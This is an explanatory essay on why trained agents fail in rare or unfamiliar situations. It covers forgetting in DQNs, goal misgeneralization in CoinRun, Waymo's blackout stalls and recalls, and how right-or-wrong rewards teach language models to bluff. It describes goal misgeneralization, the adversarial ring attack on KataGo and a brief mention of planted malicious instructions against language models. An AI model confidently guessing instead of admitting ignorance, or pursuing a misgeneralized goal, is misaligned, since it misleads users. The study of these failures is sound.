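An agent that learns to avoid a disaster stops collecting data about it, and the same can happen with any outcome that a policy stops producing. Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, trained bidding policies for repeated auctions, where a small change in a bid can turn a win into a loss. Some policies improved substantially and then got stuck with almost no reward, because they rarely sampled the outcomes that could have corrected them.

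Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, studied forgetting in deep Q-networks, or DQNs. A DQN is a neural network that estimates the return of each action in each situation, and the agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate. After a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ with reward $r$, training moves the estimate for the action just taken towards a target:

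$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

A neural network uses the same weights for all situations, so training on common ones also changes its estimates for those the agent no longer visits. In a table with a separate entry for every situation, the entry for a cliff edge would stay the same until the agent returned there.

DQNs train on random samples from a replay buffer of past experience. This delays the forgetting of rare disasters, but the forgetting still gets worse as a successful policy adds more data. If the buffer keeps only recent experience, the disasters eventually drop out. If it keeps everything, they become a shrinking share of the data. For example, ten disasters in the first 100,000 steps are 1 in 10,000 of the steps at that point, but only 1 in a million after 10 million steps.

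Lipton and colleagues designed a game called Adventure Seeker to show this. The player stands at a position between 0 and 1 on a hill that slopes up to the right, and each step moves it about 0.01 left or right, with some random noise. The reward at each step equals the position, but going past either end is fatal. The best policy is to go right below some threshold and left above it. The DQN quickly learned a good policy, but with further training it collapsed into always going right and fell off the hill. Because the reward rises all the way to the edge, a network that has forgotten the drop is likely to estimate that further right is better.

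In the second toy task, Cart-Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The pole can fall to either side and the cart can run off either end of the screen. A perfect policy never fails, but the DQN settled into a constant rate of failures.

### Intrinsic fear

As a remedy, Lipton and colleagues propose a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability that a state will lead to catastrophe within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the algorithm puts the states from the last few steps into a danger buffer and the earlier states of the episode into a safe buffer. The fear model trains on equal numbers from each, so dangerous states always make up half its training data, however rare they become in the agent's experience. The algorithm keeps every dangerous state, which is practical because there are few.

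The fear model then lowers the DQN's target:

$$y = r + \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - \lambda F(s')$$

where $F(s')$ is the estimated probability of catastrophe and $\lambda$, the fear factor, sets the size of the penalty. In Adventure Seeker $\lambda$ was 40. A state with a 50% estimated risk therefore carried a penalty of 20, while the largest possible reward for a step was 1. The algorithm phased the penalty in gradually, which made training more stable.

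Lipton and colleagues also tested the method on three Atari games and counted every lost life as a catastrophe. In Seaquest a diver shoots fish and must surface for air, in Asteroids a ship shoots rocks and must avoid colliding with them, and in Freeway a chicken crosses a busy road.

| Task | Ordinary DQN | DQN with intrinsic fear |
|---|---|---|
| Adventure Seeker | Kept dying periodically | No deaths after the first 14 runs |
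| Cart-Pole | Constant rate of failures | Much better, given a long enough warning |
| Seaquest | Lower reward | Higher reward, but a similar rate of lost lives |
| Asteroids | Lower reward | Higher reward and fewer lost lives |
| Freeway | No reward in the time allowed | Learned to cross the road |

The toy tasks give the clearest evidence about forgetting. In Freeway, the ordinary DQN never learned anything it could forget, so the improvement came from the extra guidance. In Seaquest, the agent may have found that extra points were worth losing lives, despite a fear factor of 0.5.

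Showing the DQN its catastrophes more often did not help. Lipton and colleagues think the agent needs to learn about the danger zone leading up to a catastrophe, and results on Cart-Pole support this. With a short fear radius, some training runs produced fear models that reacted only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. In successful runs, the fear model often predicted values between 0.1 and 0.5 in mildly dangerous states, which gave the agent an earlier signal. The final experiments used a radius of 20.

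A penalty can also make an agent too cautious. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its time in the danger zone, the best policy under the penalty earns at most $\lambda\varepsilon$ less reward per step on average. With $\lambda = 40$, the loss is at most 0.04 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%, but at 2.5% the bound is 1, the whole range of rewards, so it guarantees nothing. The method is therefore unsuited to jobs such as rescue work, where doing well means spending time near danger.

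A more basic limit is that the fear model learns only from catastrophes that have already happened and that someone can recognize as catastrophes. Intrinsic fear therefore can't help an agent avoid its first catastrophe. In the 1-in-10,000 task, the danger buffer would still be empty after 1,000 episodes in about 90% of runs.

### More evidence on forgetting

*Trial without Error* (2017) tested forgetting directly in the video game Pong. Part of the screen was off limits, and a program trained on a human overseer's decisions blocked every attempt to enter it and imposed a penalty larger than anything the agent could earn in a game. The agent mastered Pong but kept trying to enter the forbidden zone, about 0.012 times per episode. When the researchers switched off learning, the rate fell to 0.003. The agent normally chose its actions partly at random, so they also tested it always taking its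 most probable action. It then made 0.079 attempts per episode with learning on and none with learning off.

Randomness alone does not explain the agent's attempts at forbidden actions. While the network was still learning, the probability it assigned to a forbidden action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. Freezing the network stops it from forgetting to avoid such actions, but the agent can then no longer learn or adapt to change.

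Forgetting remains a problem. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes learning a sequence of tasks as a major unresolved problem in machine learning. Preventing forgetting can also conflict with making agents safe. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), methods built for safety had fewer violations than ordinary ones but forgot more, while methods built to prevent forgetting remembered more but had more violations than the safety methods. Combining the two approaches led to the fewest violations and the second-least forgetting, but sacrificed some reward.

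An agent can also underestimate a danger that it still remembers. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, studied agents that learn a separate estimate of future safety costs. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 8 or 12. An agent that picks the action with the lower estimate will expect a cost of 8 three times out of four and 12 otherwise, which averages 9. The errors in the individual estimates average to zero, but picking the lower one makes the agent too optimistic on average. Gao and colleagues measured this underestimation in two established algorithms by comparing the predicted costs with the average cost over 1,000 episodes.

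Their remedy resembles intrinsic fear. The agent stores unsafe states in a memory and adds a penalty to states that resemble them. This greatly reduced violations in simulated navigation tasks, and no violations occurred during training in four running tasks with a speed limit. A fixed extra penalty for every state worked worse, so the improvement did not come from general caution. But the memory holds unsafe states from the previous version of the policy, so it helps less with dangers the agent last met long ago. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also uses a fear signal, but trains a driving agent to keep its average fear below a limit instead of avoiding all fear.

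### When the training situations are not the whole world

An agent could remember every disaster from its training situations and still fail in a new situation. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) explains why the best policy in training can be a poor choice in new situations, even those drawn from the same distribution.

The first experiment by Ghosh and colleagues is a guessing game with FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing pictures in ten categories. The agent sees a picture and guesses its category. A correct guess ends the episode. After a wrong guess, the agent loses 1 point and guesses again, up to 20 times. They trained a DQN on 10,000 pictures. On a new picture, it either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong answer until the episode ended.

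The repetition looks foolish, but nothing in training discourages it. The agent can learn the correct label of every training picture, so it never needs a second guess there. Suppose a new picture leaves it 80% sure of "shirt", with 15% for "coat" and 5% for "dress". These are the average scores for four ways of playing:

| Strategy | Average return on the new picture |
|---|---|
| Repeat "shirt" every time | −4.0 |
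| Guess "shirt", then guess at random among all ten | −1.8 |
| Guess at random every time, with the best fixed probabilities | −1.3 |
| Guess "shirt", then "coat", then "dress" | −0.25 |

Ghosh and colleagues show that the third strategy works best when the agent guesses each answer with probability proportional to the square root of its belief in that answer, so here it should guess "shirt" about 59% of the time. An agent with memory does better by eliminating wrong answers. In the experiment, the agent that guessed at random after a first mistake and the agent that worked by elimination both beat the DQN on new pictures, although all three did equally well in training.

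The picture itself determines the answer, so nothing is hidden in the ordinary sense. What the agent lacks is the rule that connects pictures to labels, and its training examples do not settle that rule completely. Ghosh and colleagues represent this uncertainty as an epistemic POMDP, the kind of problem with a hidden parameter that included the hospital robot's floor. Let $D$ be the training data and $P(M \mid D)$ the probability that the true environment is $M$, given those data. Each episode draws one environment from this distribution and keeps it fixed, but does not reveal it to the agent. The policy's score is

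$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right]$$

where $J_M(\pi)$ is its expected return in environment $M$. If the starting beliefs are right, this equals the return to expect in use. Standard training instead finds the best policy for the one environment made up of the training situations.

A policy can be the best one in almost every possible environment and still have a terrible average. In a proof by Ghosh and colleagues, an agent can either stay, which earns 0, or switch. Switching earns 1 in environment A and costs $c$ in environment B. If B has probability $\varepsilon$, always switching earns an average of

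$$1 - (c+1)\varepsilon$$

per step. With $\varepsilon$ at 1 in 10,000 and $c$ at 49,999, this is again −4. Choosing at random earns −2 and always staying earns 0, even though switching is the best policy with probability 99.99%.

The numbers are the same as in the earlier task, where each risky choice had its own small chance of disaster, so repeating it would eventually reveal the risk. In this task, however, the danger is a fixed property of the environment. An agent that trains in A could switch a million times without seeing a loss, and learn nothing about the loss it would suffer in B.

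### Does hedging work?

Ghosh and colleagues cannot calculate the exact distribution over environments for a complicated task, so they approximate it with an algorithm called LEEP. It trains four policies, each on a different random resample of the training levels, and penalizes each for disagreeing with a combined policy. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four gives it, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1, so an action can stay likely even if only one policy favors it. If three policies always go left and one always goes right, the combined policy goes each way half the time, whereas an average would go right only a quarter of the time.

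The experiments compared LEEP with PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm, on four video games from the Procgen benchmark. The agents trained on 200 levels and then played levels from the full range. Averaged over five repetitions, LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and about the same in BigFish. In Maze, four policies without the disagreement penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, so LEEP's gain there did not come only from having several policies.

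The result most relevant to overconfidence came from Maze with only 50 training levels. As PPO kept training on those levels, its score on new ones fell until it was worse than that of the untrained, random policy it had started from. LEEP avoided this decline. These games show that hedging helps with unfamiliar levels, but none of them specifically tests rare disasters, so the claim that hedging helps with those rests on the proof.

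Training in more situations, rather than for more episodes, can help. Ghosh and colleagues describe a robot zookeeper that must find the otters. It can read a map or look through the windows, and looking works 95% of the time. The robot reads maps perfectly in the zoos where it trained, so it learns to rely on them, even if it would misread one new map in ten. With enough training zoos, it could learn to read maps properly. But the extra situations must resemble the ones the agent will face in use. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that even unlimited data and computation would only teach an agent to solve its training task.

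Hedging also has limits. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) distinguishes small differences between environments, such as a change in friction, from incompatible ones, such as a reversed motor. One policy can handle a range of friction levels, but no single action is right for both a normal motor and a reversed one, so the agent has to work out which motor it has and adapt.

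Later researchers have applied the epistemic POMDP to agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) does so because the data cover only some situations and actions, which leaves the agent uncertain about the rest. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) takes the same approach and describes it as neutral towards this uncertainty, because the agent maximizes its average outcome over the possible environments. Under a pessimistic rule, or one based on conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome in a chosen worst share of cases, the agent would instead assume the worst.

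An average over possible environments can include a disaster only if at least one of those environments does. LEEP builds its environments by resampling the training levels, so if every corridor in training was dry, all four of its policies will learn only on dry floors.

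## What happens when trained agents meet situations they never trained on?

Some trained agents lose their skill in new situations, while others keep it but use it for the wrong purpose. A high training score is a poor predictor of either failure, and an agent's own estimates can stay confident until it fails. The clearest evidence comes from games, where researchers can control exactly which situations an agent has encountered.

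### How many levels are enough?

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a video game called CoinRun to measure how well agents play levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left and has to reach a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills it, and the coin is the only reward. A generator can produce about four billion levels, so the researchers could choose how many each agent saw. Some agents trained on a fixed set of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and others got a random new level in every episode. All the agents trained for 256 million steps and then played new levels from the same generator.

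| Training levels | Smaller network: training levels solved | Smaller network: new levels solved | Larger network: training levels solved | Larger network: new levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 99% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 73% | 98% | 85% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 78% | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 89% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Unlimited | 91% | 90% | 98% | 98% |

After training on 100 levels, the agents failed on fewer than 1% of those levels but on a third of new ones. Among agents with the smaller network, those that scored best in training did worst on new levels, probably because a small network can memorize 100 levels but not 16,000.

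Training on more levels eventually closed the gap between training levels and new ones, but the number needed depended on the network and the game. In a maze game, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those and 87% of new ones, and the gap disappeared only at about 128,000 mazes. Making the CoinRun agents act more randomly during training also helped, more than several standard techniques against overfitting did.

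These levels were new only in their details, because the same generator produced them all. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) warns that training on generated levels can replace overfitting to particular levels with overfitting to the generator. In CoinRun, for example, the generator always puts the coin at the far right, so even an agent trained on unlimited levels never sees a coin anywhere else.

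### The right skills and the wrong target

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun with the coin at the right-hand end of each level, then tested them with the coin at a random location. The agents still avoided the obstacles and reached the right-hand end, but they generally ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent stays capable in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal from the one rewarded in training. The reward function was correct, but going right and getting the coin had always earned the same reward, so the agent had no reason in training to prefer getting the coin.

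A success rate alone can make this failure look like partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin 59% of the time, but a baseline agent collected it 55.5% of the time, since an agent that ignores the coin can still run into it on the way to the end.

The agent's value function, its estimate of future reward, was wrong as well. Langosco and colleagues compared its output for 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The agent was measurably overconfident, since it predicted a reward where there no longer was one. The researchers also made the end wall permeable. The value estimate was highest just before the wall, yet the agent went straight through and kept moving right all 114 times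 it got there. An engineer inferring the agent's goal from its value estimates would have expected it to stop.

A little variety in training can prevent the problem. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins spread over only the last fifth of a level could collect them anywhere in it. Other tasks needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues started with a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, then widened the region where it could appear. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

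Sometimes the training data do not determine the right behaviour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about shape or colour, and the training rewards were consistent with either.

### Why rare counterexamples have little effect

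Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few informative levels may not be enough. Suppose the return in each level lies between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from its usual corner in 1% of training levels. A policy that always heads for the corner has an average return at most 0.01 below the best policy's. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average return may therefore produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal. For the same reason, the hospital robot's rare spills barely affected its average return.

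Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three small maze games by varying the share of informative levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels taught agents the wrong goal in two of the games until the share reached about 10%, and in the third until it reached 1%.

Their remedy is to choose training levels by regret, which is the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret when the cheese is somewhere else, so this method selects such levels more often. The strongest version, which could edit levels and calculate the best possible return exactly, worked in all three games at every share of informative levels above zero that they tested. But exact calculation is seldom possible outside a small maze. When the same method had to estimate the best return from experience,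 it did worse than ordinary training in the most complicated game. If informative levels never occurred, the method worked only if its edits could create them.

### KataGo meets an opponent

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, a Go program that had learned by playing against itself. At the time, KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program and far better than any human.

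Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could see how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but not the network's weights. Their first adversary got KataGo, playing without look-ahead, to pass too early and end the game behind on points. They blocked that trick and trained another adversary, which learned a better one. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring.

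The ring attack won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 "visits" per move, a measure of how far it looks ahead. At that setting, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Even with 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end home hardware, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

Human amateurs can beat the adversary at Go. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then used its strategy, without a computer's help, to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

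For most of a game it was about to lose, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. This is the laboratory result closest to Taleb's turkey. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small fraction of its training games from ring positions, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defense and two others. They measured how each defended program did against an existing attack, then trained a new adversary against that program.

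| Defense | Existing attack | New ring attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training on hand-made ring positions | Original adversary never won | Won 65% at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 version and 56% at 65,536 against the May 2024 version |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defense | Earlier adversaries won a few percent of games | Won 42% at 65,536 visits |
| A different type of neural network | Original adversary won 2.5% at 512 visits | Won 78% at 65,536 visits |

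Human players find the new rings much like the old ones and about as easy to defend against. KataGo had learned to handle particular rings without learning how to handle rings in general. It was also vulnerable to at least one unrelated trick, in which it gave away two stones for no reason. The adversary that found this trick won 91% of games at 512 visits.

The defenses did make attacks require more computing power. After the nine rounds, an adversary trained with less than 5% of the defended program's computing power won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, although finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

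The result for the different network rules out the explanation that the weakness came from the image-processing design most Go programs share. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. A program that trains only against opponents that play the way it does may never encounter the positions that this way of playing avoids.

### Chance and opponents

A situation that arises by chance and one that an opponent chooses call for different measures of risk. Let $P(s)$ be the probability of situation $s$ in ordinary use and $L(s)$ the probability that the agent fails in it. If chance picks the situation, the failure rate is

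$$\sum_s P(s)\,L(s)$$

but an opponent who can bring about any situation will pick the worst one, which makes the failure rate

$$\max_s L(s)$$

Suppose a fatal ring arises in one ordinary Go game in a million, and KataGo loses 97% of the games in which it does. A record of 1,000 ordinary games would almost certainly not contain one, and the weakness would hardly affect KataGo's results against ordinary players. But the same weakness would make KataGo lose 97% of its games against an opponent who knows how to produce the ring.

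When failures are accidental, fixing the most common cause also lowers the failure rate and keeps it down, whereas an opponent will look for whatever weakness is left. KataGo's losses are therefore good evidence that a program can be superhuman on average and still fail terribly in the worst case, but they do not show how often such a program would fail if nobody were trying to beat it.

### Has more varied training closed the gap?

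Newer and larger systems perform better in unfamiliar situations than the CoinRun agents did, as long as their training varied in the right way. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) started with a general-purpose robot policy that could lift household objects in about 30% of simulated tasks. They then used reinforcement learning to improve it on between 1 and 144 tasks, each pairing an object with a scene, such as a particular kitchen.

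Training on a single task made the policy worse at lifting unfamiliar objects, but training on more tasks made it better. Its success rate rose by up to 58 percentage points for familiar objects in new scenes and by up to 39 points for unfamiliar objects. These gains depended on a learned value function. A simpler method that only imitated the robot's own successes improved much less on unseen tasks.

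The type of variety mattered as much as the amount. Training with one object in as many as 16 scenes barely improved the policy's performance on other objects. Training with many objects, each in one scene, improved performance on both new objects and new scenes. Korniak and colleagues suggest this is because a new object may need a new grip, while a new kitchen mostly just looks different.

Performance on some tasks could also fall even when the average improved. The method with the highest overall scores lifted wine bottles only 12% of the time after training on all 144 tasks, well below the original policy's rate. On a second, more varied set of tasks, training on more tasks affected only how much the policy forgot and did not improve performance on unseen tasks. All of these tests were in simulation.

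*Robot Generalization Beyond Volume* (2026) argues that more data makes each skill reliable, while more diverse data determines which new tasks a robot can attempt. Training against an opponent that also learns can broaden the data. In *GPT-Red* (2026), this kind of training made language models steadily more resistant to planted malicious instructions on tests kept out of training.

The gap has therefore narrowed where designers knew what to vary. Korniak and colleagues varied objects and scenes because they expected robots to meet new ones, but the hospital robot's designers did not think to vary how slippery the floors were.

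### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

Driverless taxis provide a test outside the laboratory. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark along major streets. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights. Its software treats them as four-way stops, where drivers stop and take turns. When the software has low confidence in a choice, the car may also request confirmation from a remote worker. The worker sends advice but does not take over the driving, and the car usually then proceeds.

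Waymo's statement *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published within days, explains what went wrong. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but they also sent a spike of confirmation requests, which created a backlog. Some cars stood waiting for an answer, which made the traffic jams worse.

The city's Board of Supervisors held a hearing about the blackout on March 2, 2026. According to a summary by the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. Waymo seems to have had fewer cars than that in the city, so the figure may count stalls instead of cars. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the car by hand. Stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

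The surge also slowed Waymo's answers on its hotline for emergency crews, so the city had trouble reporting stuck cars when the most cars were stuck. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, called Waymo's chief executive to ask that the company take its cars off the road. Waymo suspended service on Saturday evening, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It resumed service on Sunday afternoon.

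At the time, outside experts suspected that the blackout had knocked out the mobile network and cut the cars off from their remote helpers. Waymo blamed the number of requests. Both may have contributed, but Waymo has not released enough information to determine whether they did. At the hearing, the company declined to say how many remote operators it has for each car or how long the stalled cars blocked traffic.

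Harmless requests can become a serious problem when they arrive together. As a hypothetical example, suppose the remote team can answer ten requests a minute. If 300 requests arrive evenly over ten hours, one every two minutes, each gets an immediate answer. If the same 300 arrive within a minute or so, the last car waits about half an hour, possibly in the middle of an intersection.

On an ordinary day, self-driving cars need help for unrelated reasons. If each of 1,000 cars has a 1% chance of needing help at any given moment, about ten will need it at once, and more than 20 hardly ever will. In a blackout, hundreds of cars need help at once for the same reason. Years of ordinary requests would show how often a car needs help but not how many cars might need it together. Simulations that test one car at a time would miss the problem too.

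The cars requested help when they were unsure, so the overconfidence was in the plan for answering them rather than in the individual cars. Waymo said it had set up the confirmation checks early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. Like the turkey's feedings, those outages were accurate evidence about a narrower range of conditions than the one that mattered.

In the terms used earlier, the blackout was a known risk that is rare at this scale, not a black swan, at least for people who study such systems. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the US road safety regulator, told reporters, "This is not an edge case," and added that California loses power all the time. Waymo had prepared its cars to handle outages one intersection at a time.

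Waymo did not explain in its statement how its software learned to drive, so we cannot tell from the incident whether reinforcement learning played a part. The company did say that its cars now receive information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections with less hesitation. This should reduce the number of requests in the next blackout, but it may not help in an earthquake, the scenario that worries Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety. An earthquake could disrupt the cars' driving in many other ways at once.

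### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's next widely reported failures involved road works. In June 2026, the company recalled 3,871 robotaxis after some had driven into active freeway construction zones (TechSpot, *Waymo recalls 3,871 Robotaxis after cars drove into active construction zones*, 2026). The problem recurred, and in November California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, according to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The company says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit.

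On November 20, days after the ban, Waymo announced two more recalls. Rivers (2026) writes in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that they covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One was for cars that entered closed freeway lanes, and the other was for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed lanes and notes that Waymo had no final remedy for the problem.

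Road works and police officers directing traffic are ordinary parts of driving, so these failures are not black swans either. They show that a recall doesn't prove a problem is solved. As with KataGo's rings, the cars may have learned to handle some closures without learning to recognize closures in general, although the road works were not designed to fool them.

### A good average and an untested extreme

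Waymo's overall safety record is nevertheless very good. Sataua reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. An independent study of roughly 50 million miles by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers (1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06), according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

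An average like this can stay low even if the cars perform terribly in rare conditions. Suppose one mile in 10,000 involves an emergency, and Waymo's cars crash in those miles 100 times as often as human drivers normally do. Over 50 million miles, that would mean 5,000 emergency miles and about two extra crashes. The overall rate would rise from 1.28 to 1.32 per million miles, which is still 67% below the human rate.

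The average also depends on where the cars drive. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reported that, in the institute's study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. If the company moved more of its cars to San Francisco, its overall advantage would probably shrink even with the same software.

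Crash statistics also leave out some kinds of harm, such as the delay when a car blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes. Waymo's 270 million miles include the day of the blackout, but the stalls barely affect a count of injury crashes.

Some risks should also be measured per emergency rather than per mile. If a type of accident strikes cars independently and has never happened in 270 million miles, the rule of three puts its rate below about one in 90 million miles, with 95% confidence. But a blackout affects every car in the area on the same day, so a thousand cars in one blackout are closer to one observation than to a thousand. The relevant sample size is the number of citywide emergencies the fleet has been through. Even if it had come through three without serious trouble, the chance of serious trouble in the next one could still be as high as 63% at the same confidence level, and more miles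 on ordinary days would not lower that figure.

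## Does training with rewards make language models overconfident?

A language model can become overconfident even without a rare event, because the usual way of marking its answers penalizes a wrong answer no more than declining to answer. Many developers improve these models, which are neural networks that write text, by reinforcement learning. The question is the situation, and the answer is the action. In the simplest scheme, a correct answer earns a reward of 1, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0.

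### Why guessing pays

Suppose a language model earns 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or for admitting ignorance. If a user asks for the birthday of someone the model knows nothing about, a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so a guess earns about 0.003 points on average, slightly more than admitting ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that "I don't know" is never the best response under this kind of scoring, whatever the model believes about the answer. They compare the models to students bluffing in an exam that has no penalty for wrong answers. When they asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

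Training can turn this small advantage into a habit. It often compares a group of attempts at the same question, as in the text game about opening a chest. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts and guesses in ten of them, with a 10% chance of being right each time. On average, one guess succeeds, and training makes it more likely and the other 19 attempts less likely, including the ten "I don't know" answers. If every guess fails, training changes nothing. "I don't know" never scores above the group's average, so training never reinforces it.

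Unlike the hospital robot, which never fell in training, the model makes mistakes constantly, but the penalty for them is zero.

### What models learn before the rewards

Some of the wrong answers come from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining alone produces confident falsehoods, or hallucinations, even if every sentence in the training text is true. For example, birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorize them. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear just once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

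The argument builds on an estimate by Alan Turing, in which the share of observations that occurred exactly once approximates the probability that the next one will be something new. The estimate works for birthdays because the text mentions many people only once. It would not have helped the turkey, because a record of 1,000 identical feedings contains nothing that happened exactly once, which makes the estimated probability of a new kind of day zero.

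Pretraining tends to produce good calibration, meaning that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model consistently gave its top answers too much probability, lowering those probabilities would improve its predictions, so training pushes it to lower them. In OpenAI's test of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, the probabilities the model gave to the options closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but matched it less closely after reinforcement learning. This suggests that reinforcement learning can worsen calibration, but GPT-4's reinforcement learning relied heavily on human ratings of its answers, so the test does not isolate the effect of right-or-wrong marking.

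### Charging for mistakes

One remedy is to charge for wrong answers and announce the price. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than a fraction $t$ confident, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. A model with probability $p$ of being right then expects

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

from answering, which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. For $t = 0.9$ the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would lose an average of 1 point by answering, so it should decline.

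They want these penalties in the main tests that developers compete on, because a separate test of honesty will not change much if the others reward bluffing. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine marked answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its marking guide an admission of ignorance could still score lower than a fair answer that contained hallucinations.

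### Rewarding an honest number

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, put the charge into training itself. Their model gives an answer together with a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and its reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is certain and right earns 1, and one that is certain and wrong earns −1. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero costs nothing.

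If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$p - \left[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\right] = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when $q = p$, so the model gets the highest average reward, $p^2$, by stating its true chance of being right. An answer with a 30% chance of being right earns an average of 0.09 if the stated confidence is 30%, but −0.40 if it is 100%.

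The reward still favors accuracy, because $p^2$ grows with $p$. A model that reports its confidence honestly earns 0.36 on average for an answer that is 60% likely to be right and 0.49 for one that is 70% likely. The model also has no incentive to withhold an answer. It can give a doubtful answer, label it as doubtful and let the user decide whether to rely on it.

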